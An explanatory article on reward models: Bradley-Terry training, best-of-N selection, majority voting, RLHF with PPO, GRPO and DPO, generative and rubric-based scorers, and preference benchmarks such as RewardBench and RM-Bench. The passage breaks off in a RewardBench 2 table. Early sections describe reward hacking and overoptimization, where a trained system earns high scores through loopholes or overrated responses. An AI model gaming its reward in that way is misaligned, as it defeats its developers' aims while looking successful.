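# Reward Models and Process Reward Models: Training, Benchmarks and Reproducibility

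## What reward models are and how they are used

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of a language model. The score is usually a single number, and a higher number is supposed to mean a better output. Developers use the scores to pick the best of several outputs, filter training data and train the language model itself.

Reward models became widely known through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI credited in its announcement of ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. The designer of a board game system can write the reward as a rule, such as one point for a win, but nobody has such a rule for a helpful answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that success is often hard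 to define or measure, and that a badly chosen reward can lead to reward hacking, in which the system earns a high reward through loopholes without achieving the designer's aim. RLHF replaces the hand-written rule with a reward model, which learns from people's judgements.

### Preferences and correct answers

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the system that chooses actions. Here, it is the language model whose outputs the reward model scores. It takes in a text, the prompt, and generates another, the response. A game-playing system may receive a reward after each move, but standard RLHF treats the whole response as one action and gives it one reward.

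*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. One reply tells the user to run through the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. Another acknowledges that the situation is stressful, suggests a single practice run and one or two points to get across, and recommends rest. Neither reply is false and their advice is much the same, but many people would pick the second. If a labeller does, the prompt and the two replies form a preference pair, with the second reply marked as chosen and the first as rejected.

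A reward model learns from thousands of these pairs to give the chosen response the higher score. The usual training loss, based on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, depends only on the difference between the two scores. A score of 3.2 therefore means little until it is compared with the score of another response to the same prompt. The labels are also noisy because people disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the labellers who supplied the comparisons agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

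Other tasks have a right answer. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person get? A solution takes three steps:

1. Four batches of two dozen make 4 × 2 = 8 dozen.
2. Eight dozen cookies are 8 × 12 = 96 cookies.
3. Each of the 16 people gets 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies.

One slip is enough to spoil the result. A solver who forgets that each batch holds two dozen ends up with 3.

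A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a solution like this one is correct. If the correct answer is known, a few lines of code can compare the solution's last number with 6. A learned verifier takes only the problem and the solution as input and estimates how likely the solution is to be correct. Its training labels may cover only the final answer (outcome supervision) or each step (process supervision).

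An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model that a developer prompts to compare or grade responses, without special training. In *REWARDBENCH 2*, a test set for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of prompting such judges. They asked the judge either to pick the best of four responses or to rate each one separately from 1 to 10. The ratings were so coarse that several of the four responses often got the same number.

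The terminology is not settled. Wu (2025) notes in the survey *Sailing by the Stars* that "verifier" and "evaluator" are sometimes other names for a reward model. The more useful distinction is what a score measures. A verifier's score measures correctness, which someone with the answer key can check, whereas a preference score measures what people would choose, for which there may be no answer key.

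### Choosing among samples

A language model normally picks each next word, or piece of a word, partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different response on every run. Best-of-N sampling exploits this. The policy generates *N* responses to one prompt, the reward model gives them scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$, and the user sees the response with the highest score:

$$\text{selected response} = \arg\max_{j \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r_j$$

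The policy itself stays as it was. The price is *N* times the generation work for every prompt, plus the cost of scoring.

The first learned verifiers for grade-school arithmetic worked this way. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had contractors write the cookie problem and some 8,500 others like it, which they released as the GSM8K dataset. They first fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on the training problems. They then drew 100 solutions from it for each problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict that label. For each test problem, the fine-tuned model again produced 100 solutions, and the one the verifier scored highest became the answer. With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one.

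That comparison somewhat favors the verifier because the small model had 100 attempts at each problem and the large one had one. Part of the gain may come from the extra attempts and not from the verifier's scoring.

Majority voting helps to separate the two. The policy again generates many solutions, but no model scores them. A program reads off the final answers and returns the most common one:

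$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[y_i = y]$$

Here $y_i$ is the final answer of the *i*-th solution, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced this method as self-consistency. With 40 samples per problem, the method was more accurate on arithmetic than a single answer for all four language models in the study. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the accuracy of one of them, Google's PaLM-540B, rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K.

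Voting can succeed even when most of the samples are wrong. Suppose a policy reaches 6 cookies in 30% of its attempts, and the other 70% are spread evenly over seven different wrong answers. In 40 samples, the right answer gets about 12 votes and each wrong one about 4. But if 40% of the attempts make the same slip with the two dozen and arrive at 3, then 3 usually wins, and drawing more samples makes that error more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of samples, with small gains after about 40. This can be true of the average over a dataset, but it fails on any problem where the policy's most common answer is wrong.

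A verifier could help on problems where the correct solution is outvoted, by giving that solution a high score. Voting needs no labels and no second model, so a verifier is only worth adding if it beats voting on the same samples. *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning* (2025) recommends voting as the more robust choice when a reward model is noisy. Cobbe and colleagues combined the two methods by letting only the verifier's top-ranked solutions vote. With 100 samples, this worked best when the top three to five solutions voted.

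Voting works only with short final answers that a program can match. Forty replies to the nervous speaker would all be different texts, so there would be no matching answers to count.

### Training on the score

A developer can also use the scores to change the policy. The simplest way is rejection sampling, or data filtering, in which the policy generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model ranks them, and the developer fine-tunes the policy on the best. The developer does this selection once and aims to build the result into the policy, whereas best-of-N repeats the selection for every user. According to Lambert, DeepSeek used rejection sampling when it built a set of roughly 800,000 examples for its reasoning model R1.

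RLHF goes further and uses the scores directly in training. Ouyang and colleagues established the usual procedure with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written responses, using about 13,000 prompts. Next they had labellers rank the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts and trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally they trained the policy against that reward model on 31,000 prompts, with no further human labels. Labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

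In the last of these stages the policy $\pi$ maximises an objective with two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\ -\ \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\ \|\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first part is the average score $r(x,y)$ that the policy's responses *y* receive on prompts *x* from the dataset *D*. The second part is a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures this drift as the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the new policy's responses, and the constant $\beta$ scales the penalty. If training has made a response ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3. At $\beta = 0.05$, the main setting in the RLHF experiments of Malik and colleagues, the penalty for that response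 is about 0.12 points of reward.

The KL penalty is used because the reward model only approximates human judgement and was trained on a limited range of text. Most of the comparisons used to train InstructGPT's reward model came from policies close to the starting one, so its scores are unreliable for text unlike what those policies produce.

Two algorithms are commonly used to pursue this objective. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of responses that score better than expected and lowers the probability of those that score worse. The expected score comes from an additional network, the value model, which learns to predict the reward. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) describes how PPO keeps each update small. The algorithm divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and removes the incentive to push this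 ratio outside a narrow band around 1.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model, typically a network about as large as the policy. Instead, GRPO samples a group of responses to the same question and uses their average score as the expected score. Each response's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four solutions to the cookie problem is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right solution then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four earn the same score, every advantage is zero and their scores provide no training signal. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with a learned reward model and 64 samples per question raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K.

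Overoptimization means raising the reward model's score past the point where further increases lower the true quality of the responses. It happens because the score only approximates quality, and a hard enough search for high scores increasingly finds responses that the reward model overrates.

This can happen even when the policy is not being trained. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose as their 6-billion-parameter verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400 per problem, and fell beyond that. They explained that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

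### Judging the scorer

Much of the evidence on verifiers comes from mathematics, because a program can check most final answers. Four datasets recur:

- GSM8K contains grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH contains competition problems, well above the level of GSM8K.
- OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level problems in mathematics and physics, in English and Chinese.
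- Omni-MATH contains olympiad-level problems in mathematics only.

When much of this research began, models scored much higher on GSM8K than on MATH. In early 2024, *DeepSeekMath* listed GPT-4 at 92.0% on GSM8K and 52.9% on MATH.

A scorer of open-ended replies can't be checked against a known answer, and even in mathematics a learned verifier is useful mainly where the answer is not already known. Developers therefore need another way to tell whether a scorer is good before relying on it. Kaufmann and colleagues consider it an advantage of RLHF that the reward model is a separate component, which developers can evaluate on its own. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of benchmark items on which the reward model gives the chosen response the highest score. Measuring accuracy takes little compute because it requires no new responses and no training run. But developers want to know downstream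 performance, which is how well the policy does after the reward model has been used to select its outputs or train it. Measuring that directly can take a full training run for every candidate reward model. A benchmark is useful to the extent that it predicts downstream performance. Malik and colleagues concluded from their experiments that a good benchmark score is necessary for successful RLHF but does not guarantee it.

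## Training a reward model from preferences

Preference pairs usually come without scores, so training has to infer scores from the choices. The standard way to do this is a statistical method that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The model gives each item a positive strength. The probability that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength, so an item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network can output any number, including a negative one, so reward modelling sets the strength to $e^{r}$, where *r* is the score. For a prompt *x* with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, this gives

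$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)} + e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_c)}$ gives the second form. Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two scores are equal.

Training searches for the parameters that make the labellers' recorded choices most probable. In practice it minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all pairs:

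$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) = \log\big(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\big)$$

If the reward model gives the chosen reply to the nervous speaker a score of 2.0 and the other reply 1.0, the margin is +1, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the margin is −1, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. The size of the gradient on the scores is proportional to the probability that the model assigns to the rejected reply, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Training therefore pushes the scores most on pairs where the model disagrees with the labeller, including pairs that the labeller marked wrongly.

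For a single label, a wider margin always lowers the loss, but when labellers disagree, the average loss is lowest at a finite margin. If 73 out of 100 labellers choose the second reply, that margin is log(0.73/0.27), or about 1, where the predicted probability matches the observed share. But many datasets have only one label per pair, and a model trained repeatedly on the same pairs can memorise the labels along with their errors. This is why developers have usually trained reward models for one epoch, or a single pass through the data.

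The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this constant can differ for every prompt. Best-of-N sampling and GRPO are unaffected because both compare responses to the same prompt. But a developer who filters a dataset by keeping every response that scores above 3 is relying on comparisons between prompts, which were not part of the training.

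The model also assumes that one number per response can explain everyone's choices. If half of all readers strongly prefer a short reply and half strongly prefer a long one, the best-fitting margin is zero, just as it would be if nobody could tell the two replies apart. Such splits are common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) examined responses that several people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of the responses, and 24% received both low and high ratings.

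Their alternative replaces the single score with a small diffusion network, which turns random noise into a plausible score. They draw 32 scores per response and average them. In a comparison that they describe as matched for data and base model, this network averaged 66.2 over five benchmarks. ArmoRM, which combines scores for several qualities into one, averaged 62.3, and QRM, which predicts a fixed set of quantiles, averaged 64.1. Most of the network's lead comes from one benchmark, RMB. Without it, the network, ArmoRM and QRM average 63.9, 61.9 and 64.7 respectively, so the evidence that the network ranks responses better is weak. Its score distributions carry some information about disagreement, since they had several peaks more often where human raters were split.

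### The scalar head

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector called a hidden state at each one. Its last layer, the language-modelling head, turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. To build a reward model, a developer removes that layer and puts a linear layer with a single output in its place:

$$r(x,y) = w^{\top} h_{\text{last}} + b$$

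Here $h_{\text{last}}$ is the hidden state at the end of the response. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that implementations usually read the reward at this position. In a standard language model, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last position takes in the whole response. The constant *b* doesn't affect the loss because it cancels in the difference between the two rewards.

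In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, for example, the new layer adds only about four thousand weights, because the hidden states have 4,096 numbers each. Nearly everything the reward model can detect therefore has to come from the underlying language model.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives a size range of 350 million to 70 billion parameters for scalar reward models. Models of any size score a response in one forward pass, a single run of the network with no text generation. This takes little enough compute that they can score millions of responses during reinforcement learning. But the model cannot work through a calculation before scoring, and it produces no explanation that a developer could inspect.

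### The implicit reward of a DPO-trained model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It starts from the RLHF objective of the previous section, average reward minus a KL penalty. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

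The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ cannot be computed in practice because it sums over every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference between two responses' rewards. DPO puts the remaining term, $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly. After training, this term can be used to score any response and is called the policy's implicit reward.

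Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has made the chosen reply ten times as likely as before and the rejected one a tenth as likely. Their implicit rewards are about +0.23 and −0.23, a margin of 0.46, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.61.

A team that has already trained a policy with DPO can use its implicit reward as a scorer without further training. Each score takes two forward passes, one through the trained policy and one through the starting policy, so the team has to keep both models. In experiments by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, DPO trained slightly worse policies than reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model. Their starting policy scored 27.4% on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, and DPO raised this to 29.8%. Reinforcement learning against scalar reward models trained on the same preferences raised it to 30.5% with a 3-billion-parameter reward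 model and 33.2% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These figures compare the resulting policies, so they are weak evidence of how well an implicit reward ranks other models' responses.

### Generative reward models

A generative reward model keeps its language-modelling head and generates its judgement as text. Typically, it takes a prompt with two responses and ends its output with a verdict, A or B. The simplest training method raises the probability of the verdict token that matches the human label. Many recent models generate their reasoning before the verdict, and reinforcement learning then rewards verdicts that agree with the label. An LLM judge relies on a prompt alone, without this training.

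Written reasoning seems to help with ranking. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same preference labels. The generative model was clearly more accurate on two sets of response pairs, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. It had some advantage, because only it also learned from the written reasons people gave for their choices in the dataset.

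The advantage shrank when the two models supplied rewards for reinforcement learning. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the policy reached 31.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with generative rewards and 30.5% with scalar ones. With 8-billion-parameter models, it reached 35.8% and 33.2%. Reinforcement learning needs a number for each response, usually the probability of the verdict token when the generative model compares the response with a reference. After the model has written out its reasoning, that probability tends to be close to 0 or 1, so it gives little indication of how much better one response is.

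Their remedy, ranking-based reward construction, uses the reward model to compare the policy's responses with one another and sets each response's reward to the number of comparisons it wins. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 38.7%. Comparing each response with a fixed set of reference responses instead, and deciding each comparison by a majority of eight judgments, raised the score to 41.3%.

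These comparisons take a lot of computation. Comparing all 28 pairs in a group of eight responses takes 28 written judgements, whereas a scalar model needs eight forward passes. *IRPM* (2026) tries to reduce the computation by learning from pairs but grading one response at a time, which would require only eight judgements for the group.

Rewarding only the verdict has another weakness. With two options, a model that guesses is right half the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, addressed this with 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 came with human critiques. A helper model learned from the critiques to list the points that a sound judgement should cover. It then marked each point as matched (*m*), missing (*u*) or incorrect (*e*) in the reward model's own critique, and a formula combined the counts:

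$$F = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique that matches three points, misses one and gets one wrong has an *F* score of 6/9, or 0.67. An incorrect point counts against the score twice as much as a missing one. The reward model received a reward of 1 plus a bonus proportional to *F* for a correct verdict, and 0 for a wrong verdict, however good the critique was.

For a reward model built on Qwen3-4B, average accuracy over seven benchmarks rose from 62.9% before training to 65.9% with rewards for the verdict alone and 69.2% with the full method. Without the bonus, 26% of correct verdicts from a model built on Gemma 3 12B rested on a critique that disagreed with the human critique's main argument; with the bonus, 17% did. A readable explanation is useful for spotting errors, but a correct verdict does not show that its explanation is sound.

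### Grading against written rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response. For the nervous speaker, the criteria might be that the reply acknowledges the stress, offers a practical step and stays short. A judge checks the response against each criterion, and either a formula combines the results or the judge forms an overall impression from them. Developers can read the criteria and change them without retraining anything.

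Writing a rubric for every prompt by hand is slow, so many systems have a language model write one first. In *Beyond Rubrics*, Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this often made judges worse. Qwen3-8B picked the best response on RewardBench 2 in 57.0% of cases without a rubric, but in only 50.6% with rubrics it had written itself. With rubrics, the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 0.4 points on RewardBench 2 and lost 1.7 on the original RewardBench. Among the failures examined, 34% involved a missing criterion and 24% a rigid or misplaced one. The paper attributes these mainly to the rubric writer seeing only the prompt, so it cannot know how the responses will differ.

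One method replaces the rubrics with written guidance that a judge can reuse. For each domain of a benchmark, a language model is given 100 labelled cases and proposes several procedures for judging them. The method keeps the best-performing procedures, and the model then adds principles for particular situations. Adding this guidance to the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's score on RewardBench 2 to 70.5% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's from 68.3% to 86.8%, without changing either model's parameters.

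Some of this gain probably comes from learning the benchmark's conventions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved by 28 points on safety, where the right choice depends on the benchmark's criteria for which requests a model should refuse, but by only 4 points on detecting off-topic answers. The guidance also transferred poorly between some domains. Guidance written for detecting off-topic answers lowered accuracy on factuality by 21 points.

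Rubrics have done better as rewards in reinforcement learning. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, had a language model write three to five criteria per prompt after seeing four example responses, which avoids the problem that Yue and colleagues identified. The judge then compared every pair of the policy's eight responses under each criterion separately. Policies trained this way averaged 63.0 on four chat and writing benchmarks, compared with 56.1 for the best method that graded each response alone. Most of that difference comes from comparing responses, since a method that ranked them by pairwise wins without *MatrixReward*'s weighting of criteria reached 61.8.

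With five criteria, this procedure takes 140 calls to the judge for each training prompt. Asking about all the criteria in one call reduces this to 28, and doing so lowered the average by only 0.8 points. The same model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, supplied the rewards and graded the final policies, so part of the improvement may be adaptation to that judge's scoring.

### Base model, data and epochs

Published reward models usually differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why one is better. To separate the effects of these differences, Malik and colleagues trained 120 Bradley-Terry models with the same code, varying the underlying language model, preference data, learning rate and number of epochs. They tested the models on RewardBench 2.

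One of the two data mixtures, Tulu, has 270,000 pairs, and GPT-4o chose the better response in each. The other, Skywork, has 80,000 pairs that its developers selected from existing datasets. The table gives the average score of the best model for each combination.

| Language model underneath | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
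| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |

Training on the Tulu and Skywork mixtures together gave better results than training on either alone for every base model tested with all three options. On Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the Tulu data was better for factuality (75% versus 63%), and the Skywork data was better for staying on topic (92% versus 76%). Training on both gave 74% on factuality and 91% on staying on topic, close to the better mixture in each case. Using only part of either mixture lowered the scores.

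The base model mattered at least as much as the data. A reward model trained on the combined data scored 64.9 when it started from the raw Llama 3.1 8B, which had learned only to continue text, and 72.8 when it started from Meta's Instruct version, which had also been trained to follow instructions and hold conversations. Increasing the Instruct model from 8 to 70 billion parameters added just 3.3 points. Malik and colleagues also tried three versions of Tulu, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning, which scored between 68.2 and 68.7. Each figure is the best of several runs, so differences that small mean little.

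A language model's skills and biases also carry over to the reward model built on it. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, scored 71.6% on the mathematics items, while the one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 69.9%. Reward models ranked responses from their own base model, or a close relative of it, slightly higher than other reward models did.

The evidence on epochs is weaker. Eight of the 18 best models were trained for two epochs, so the usual limit of one is clearly not a rule. But this count includes only the best models, so it doesn't measure the average effect of a second epoch.

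### Forty million pairs

Malik and colleagues worked with at most 350,000 pairs. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and used 26 million of them to train eight scalar models with the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

Most of the work went into checking the labels. In the first stage, people verified a small set of pairs under a strict protocol, and a reward model trained on labels from language models was tested against that set. Where the reward model did badly, a search program fetched similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It fetched eight pairs if the model gave the human's choice a probability of 0.5 or less, and two if the probability was 0.8. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

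The second stage processed the remaining millions of pairs without human involvement. One filter kept a pair if the best reward model so far agreed with its original label, and sent the rest to the language models to judge. Another used a separate reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs, to check that the labels matched human judgement.

Averaged over seven benchmarks, the version built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 85.8, against 73.8 for the best previous open model, which has 70 billion parameters. For the versions built on Qwen3, the average rose with size, from 70.9 at 0.6 billion parameters to 75.2 at 1.7 billion, 77.8 at 4 billion and 79.3 at 8 billion. The Llama version scored 6.5 points higher than the Qwen3 version of about the same size, which is further evidence that the starting model matters a lot, even with 26 million preference pairs.

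Liu and colleagues used an early 16-million-pair version of the data to separate the effect of data quantity from that of data quality. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the small starting set did not improve the score. Adding checked pairs kept raising it, and 290,000 of them, or 1.8% of the mixture, were enough to pass the previous best 70-billion-parameter model. They also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 14 million pairs that the pipeline had discarded. Adding these swapped pairs to the training data raised the Llama 8B model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the original labels were backwards.

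In further tests on the first round of checking, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, and filtering by people added 2.3. The gain from human checking depended heavily on how people worked. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting model by 0.4 points. Notes on what to look for in each pair raised the gain to 1.1, and the full protocol, with search engines, code execution and AI assistants, raised it to 3.2. The smallest of these gains may be noise, since the three groups of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them. The "human" labels in the full protocol also involved a good deal of machine help, although a person made each final decision.

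These tests cover one of eight rounds, because repeating the whole pipeline would have cost too much. The pool also comes from public datasets, so overlap with the benchmarks could explain part of the high scores. The section on open data covers this possibility.

### Scalar against generative models

This work's ICLR 2026 abstract, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, describes the models as simple Bradley-Terry models that outperform the latest generative ones. The 2025 results support this claim for generative reward models. On RM-Bench, the best generative reward model compared scored 83.9%, and the Llama-based scalar model scored 92.8%. But a general reasoning model, OpenAI's o3-mini, did better than the scalar model on JudgeBench, which contains difficult pairs with a correct answer. It scored 86.2% at its highest reasoning setting, and the scalar model scored 80.0%. The scalar model was ahead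 on knowledge and slightly ahead on mathematics, but well behind on reasoning and coding.

Later work on small models has not overturned the claim. Li and colleagues' generative model, from *EnGRICH*, and Liu and colleagues' scalar model were both built on Qwen3-4B. The generative model scored 65.4% on RewardBench 2 and 75.1% on RM-Bench, and the scalar model scored 75.5% and 81.6%. But the generative model had 60,000 training pairs and the scalar model had 26 million, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of data than about the effect of the form of the output.

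Yue and colleagues' guided judge is a stronger challenger. Their average omits one of RewardBench 2's six domains, so the table compares the other five.

| Domain | Scalar 8B, 26 million pairs | Scalar 8B, 40 million pairs | DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.9 | 69.1 | 84.4 |
| Precise instructions | 66.2 | 67.8 | 45.0 | 76.1 |
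| Mathematics | 77.6 | 83.1 | 70.7 | 84.7 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 97.3 | 68.0 | 96.4 |
| Staying on topic | 98.4 | 99.2 | 88.6 | 92.3 |
| Average | 84.7 | 87.1 | 68.3 | 86.8 |

Overall, the guided judge matches the scalar models. It leads on precise instructions, such as avoiding a certain letter, and on mathematics, where a judge that writes can check the response before deciding. Both leads are based on few cases, because Yue and colleagues set aside 100 per domain to develop the guidance, leaving only 60 for precise instructions and 83 for mathematics. The guided judge also had labelled examples from the benchmark.

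A scalar model with enough well-checked data can match much more expensive judges, but the results don't show that scalar scoring is the better design. In the closest thing to a test with equal data, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, the generative model was better at ranking. Training a generative model on the 26 million curated pairs would show how much of the scalar models' success comes from the data, but none of these studies did this.

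## What preference benchmarks measure

Most of the comparisons in the previous section rely on preference benchmarks. A preference benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, each with two or more responses, one of which the benchmark's makers marked as the right choice. The meaning of a reward model's accuracy depends on why they marked that response.

### Facts, votes and verdicts

The prompts may come from real conversations with chatbots, older test sets or the benchmark's makers. Language models write most of the responses. Makers often use many different models, partly because a reward model gives slightly higher scores to text from its own base model.

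Benchmarks differ most in how they label the better response. Sometimes the label rests on a fact, such as that one solution to the cookie problem gives 6 and another gives 3, or that one program runs and another has a bug. No such fact shows which reply to the nervous speaker is better, so people have to vote or a language model has to judge instead.

Human preference labels depend on who votes. Wang, He and colleagues examined MultiPref, a dataset in which several people compared the same two responses. For 46% of the pairs, people chose opposite responses as the better one overall. They agreed much more about harmlessness, with fully consistent judgements in 87% of cases. If a benchmark keeps only one vote per pair, another voter would have reversed many of its labels, so even an excellent reward model will score well below 100%. Using a language model's verdict instead is cheaper, but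 accuracy then measures agreement with that model, including its mistakes.

### RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *RewardBench*, the first benchmark and leaderboard for RLHF reward models, in 2024. Each item is a preference pair, and the items cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The *RewardBench* paper describes pairs with subtle but checkable differences, such as a bug or a false statement in the rejected response.

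Three of the first five leaders were policies trained with DPO. Dedicated reward models soon scored much higher. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, released in 2024, reached 95.0, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026). Scores that high make it hard to tell good reward models apart.

RM-Bench, also from 2024, tests whether a reward model notices small differences in content when the style points the other way. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, explain its construction. Each original pair has a right and a wrong response, both detailed and formatted with Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type. A language model rewrites each response in two plainer styles, one detailed but unformatted and one short. Every version of the right response then meets every version of the wrong one, which makes nine comparisons:

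- In the three easy ones, the right response has the more elaborate style.
- In the three normal ones, the styles match.
- In the three hard ones, the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

For the cookie problem, a hard comparison might pair a one-line solution with the answer 6 and a page of headings and bullet points with the answer 3.

A reward model that Wang, Donoway and Murfet trained from Gemma 2 9B got 87.6% of the easy comparisons right, 70.6% of the normal ones and 42.4% of the hard ones, which is worse than chance. After they reweighted the training pairs and retrained the model, it relied much less on style. Its hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and its easy accuracy fell by 14.0, but its average barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%. The three separate scores are therefore more informative than the average.

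A benchmark's labels determine whether a preference for long, formatted text counts as a fault. In public preference data, the longer response wins in 56–63% of pairs, according to a study that Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite. Some preference for length raises accuracy on a benchmark with similar labels, but lowers it on RM-Bench's hard comparisons. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses both those hard comparisons and 1,000 pairs, drawn from a public collection of human votes, in which the voter preferred the response that was shorter or had less formatting. A reward model can do well on the second set by predicting the voter's taste, even where the plainer response is no more correct.

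RMB, the third benchmark from 2024, covers 49 real-world scenarios, according to *UXBench Pro* (2026). Besides pairs, it includes best-of-N lists, in which the chosen response must outscore every rejected one. These lists are closer than pairs to best-of-N sampling, where a single overrated response can displace the best one. RMB also scores helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and Wang, He and colleagues observe that some reward models do well on one and noticeably worse on the other. Malik and colleagues class RMB among the benchmarks that measure agreement with people or an LLM judge, and RewardBench and RM-Bench among those that measure correctness.

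### How RewardBench 2 works

About 70% of the prompts in Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased messages that people sent to chatbots and agreed to share. The team removed prompts that overlapped with twenty common language model benchmarks and narrowed about 3,000 candidates to 1,865. Twenty models generated responses, and people wrote some others.

| Domain | Items | Wrong responses | Basis of the label |
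|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Models' natural errors, and errors that a prompt had requested | Agreement between two LLM judges |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Text that breaks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | A program that tests the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | Incorrect solutions | Majority vote among models' answers, then a manual check of every item |
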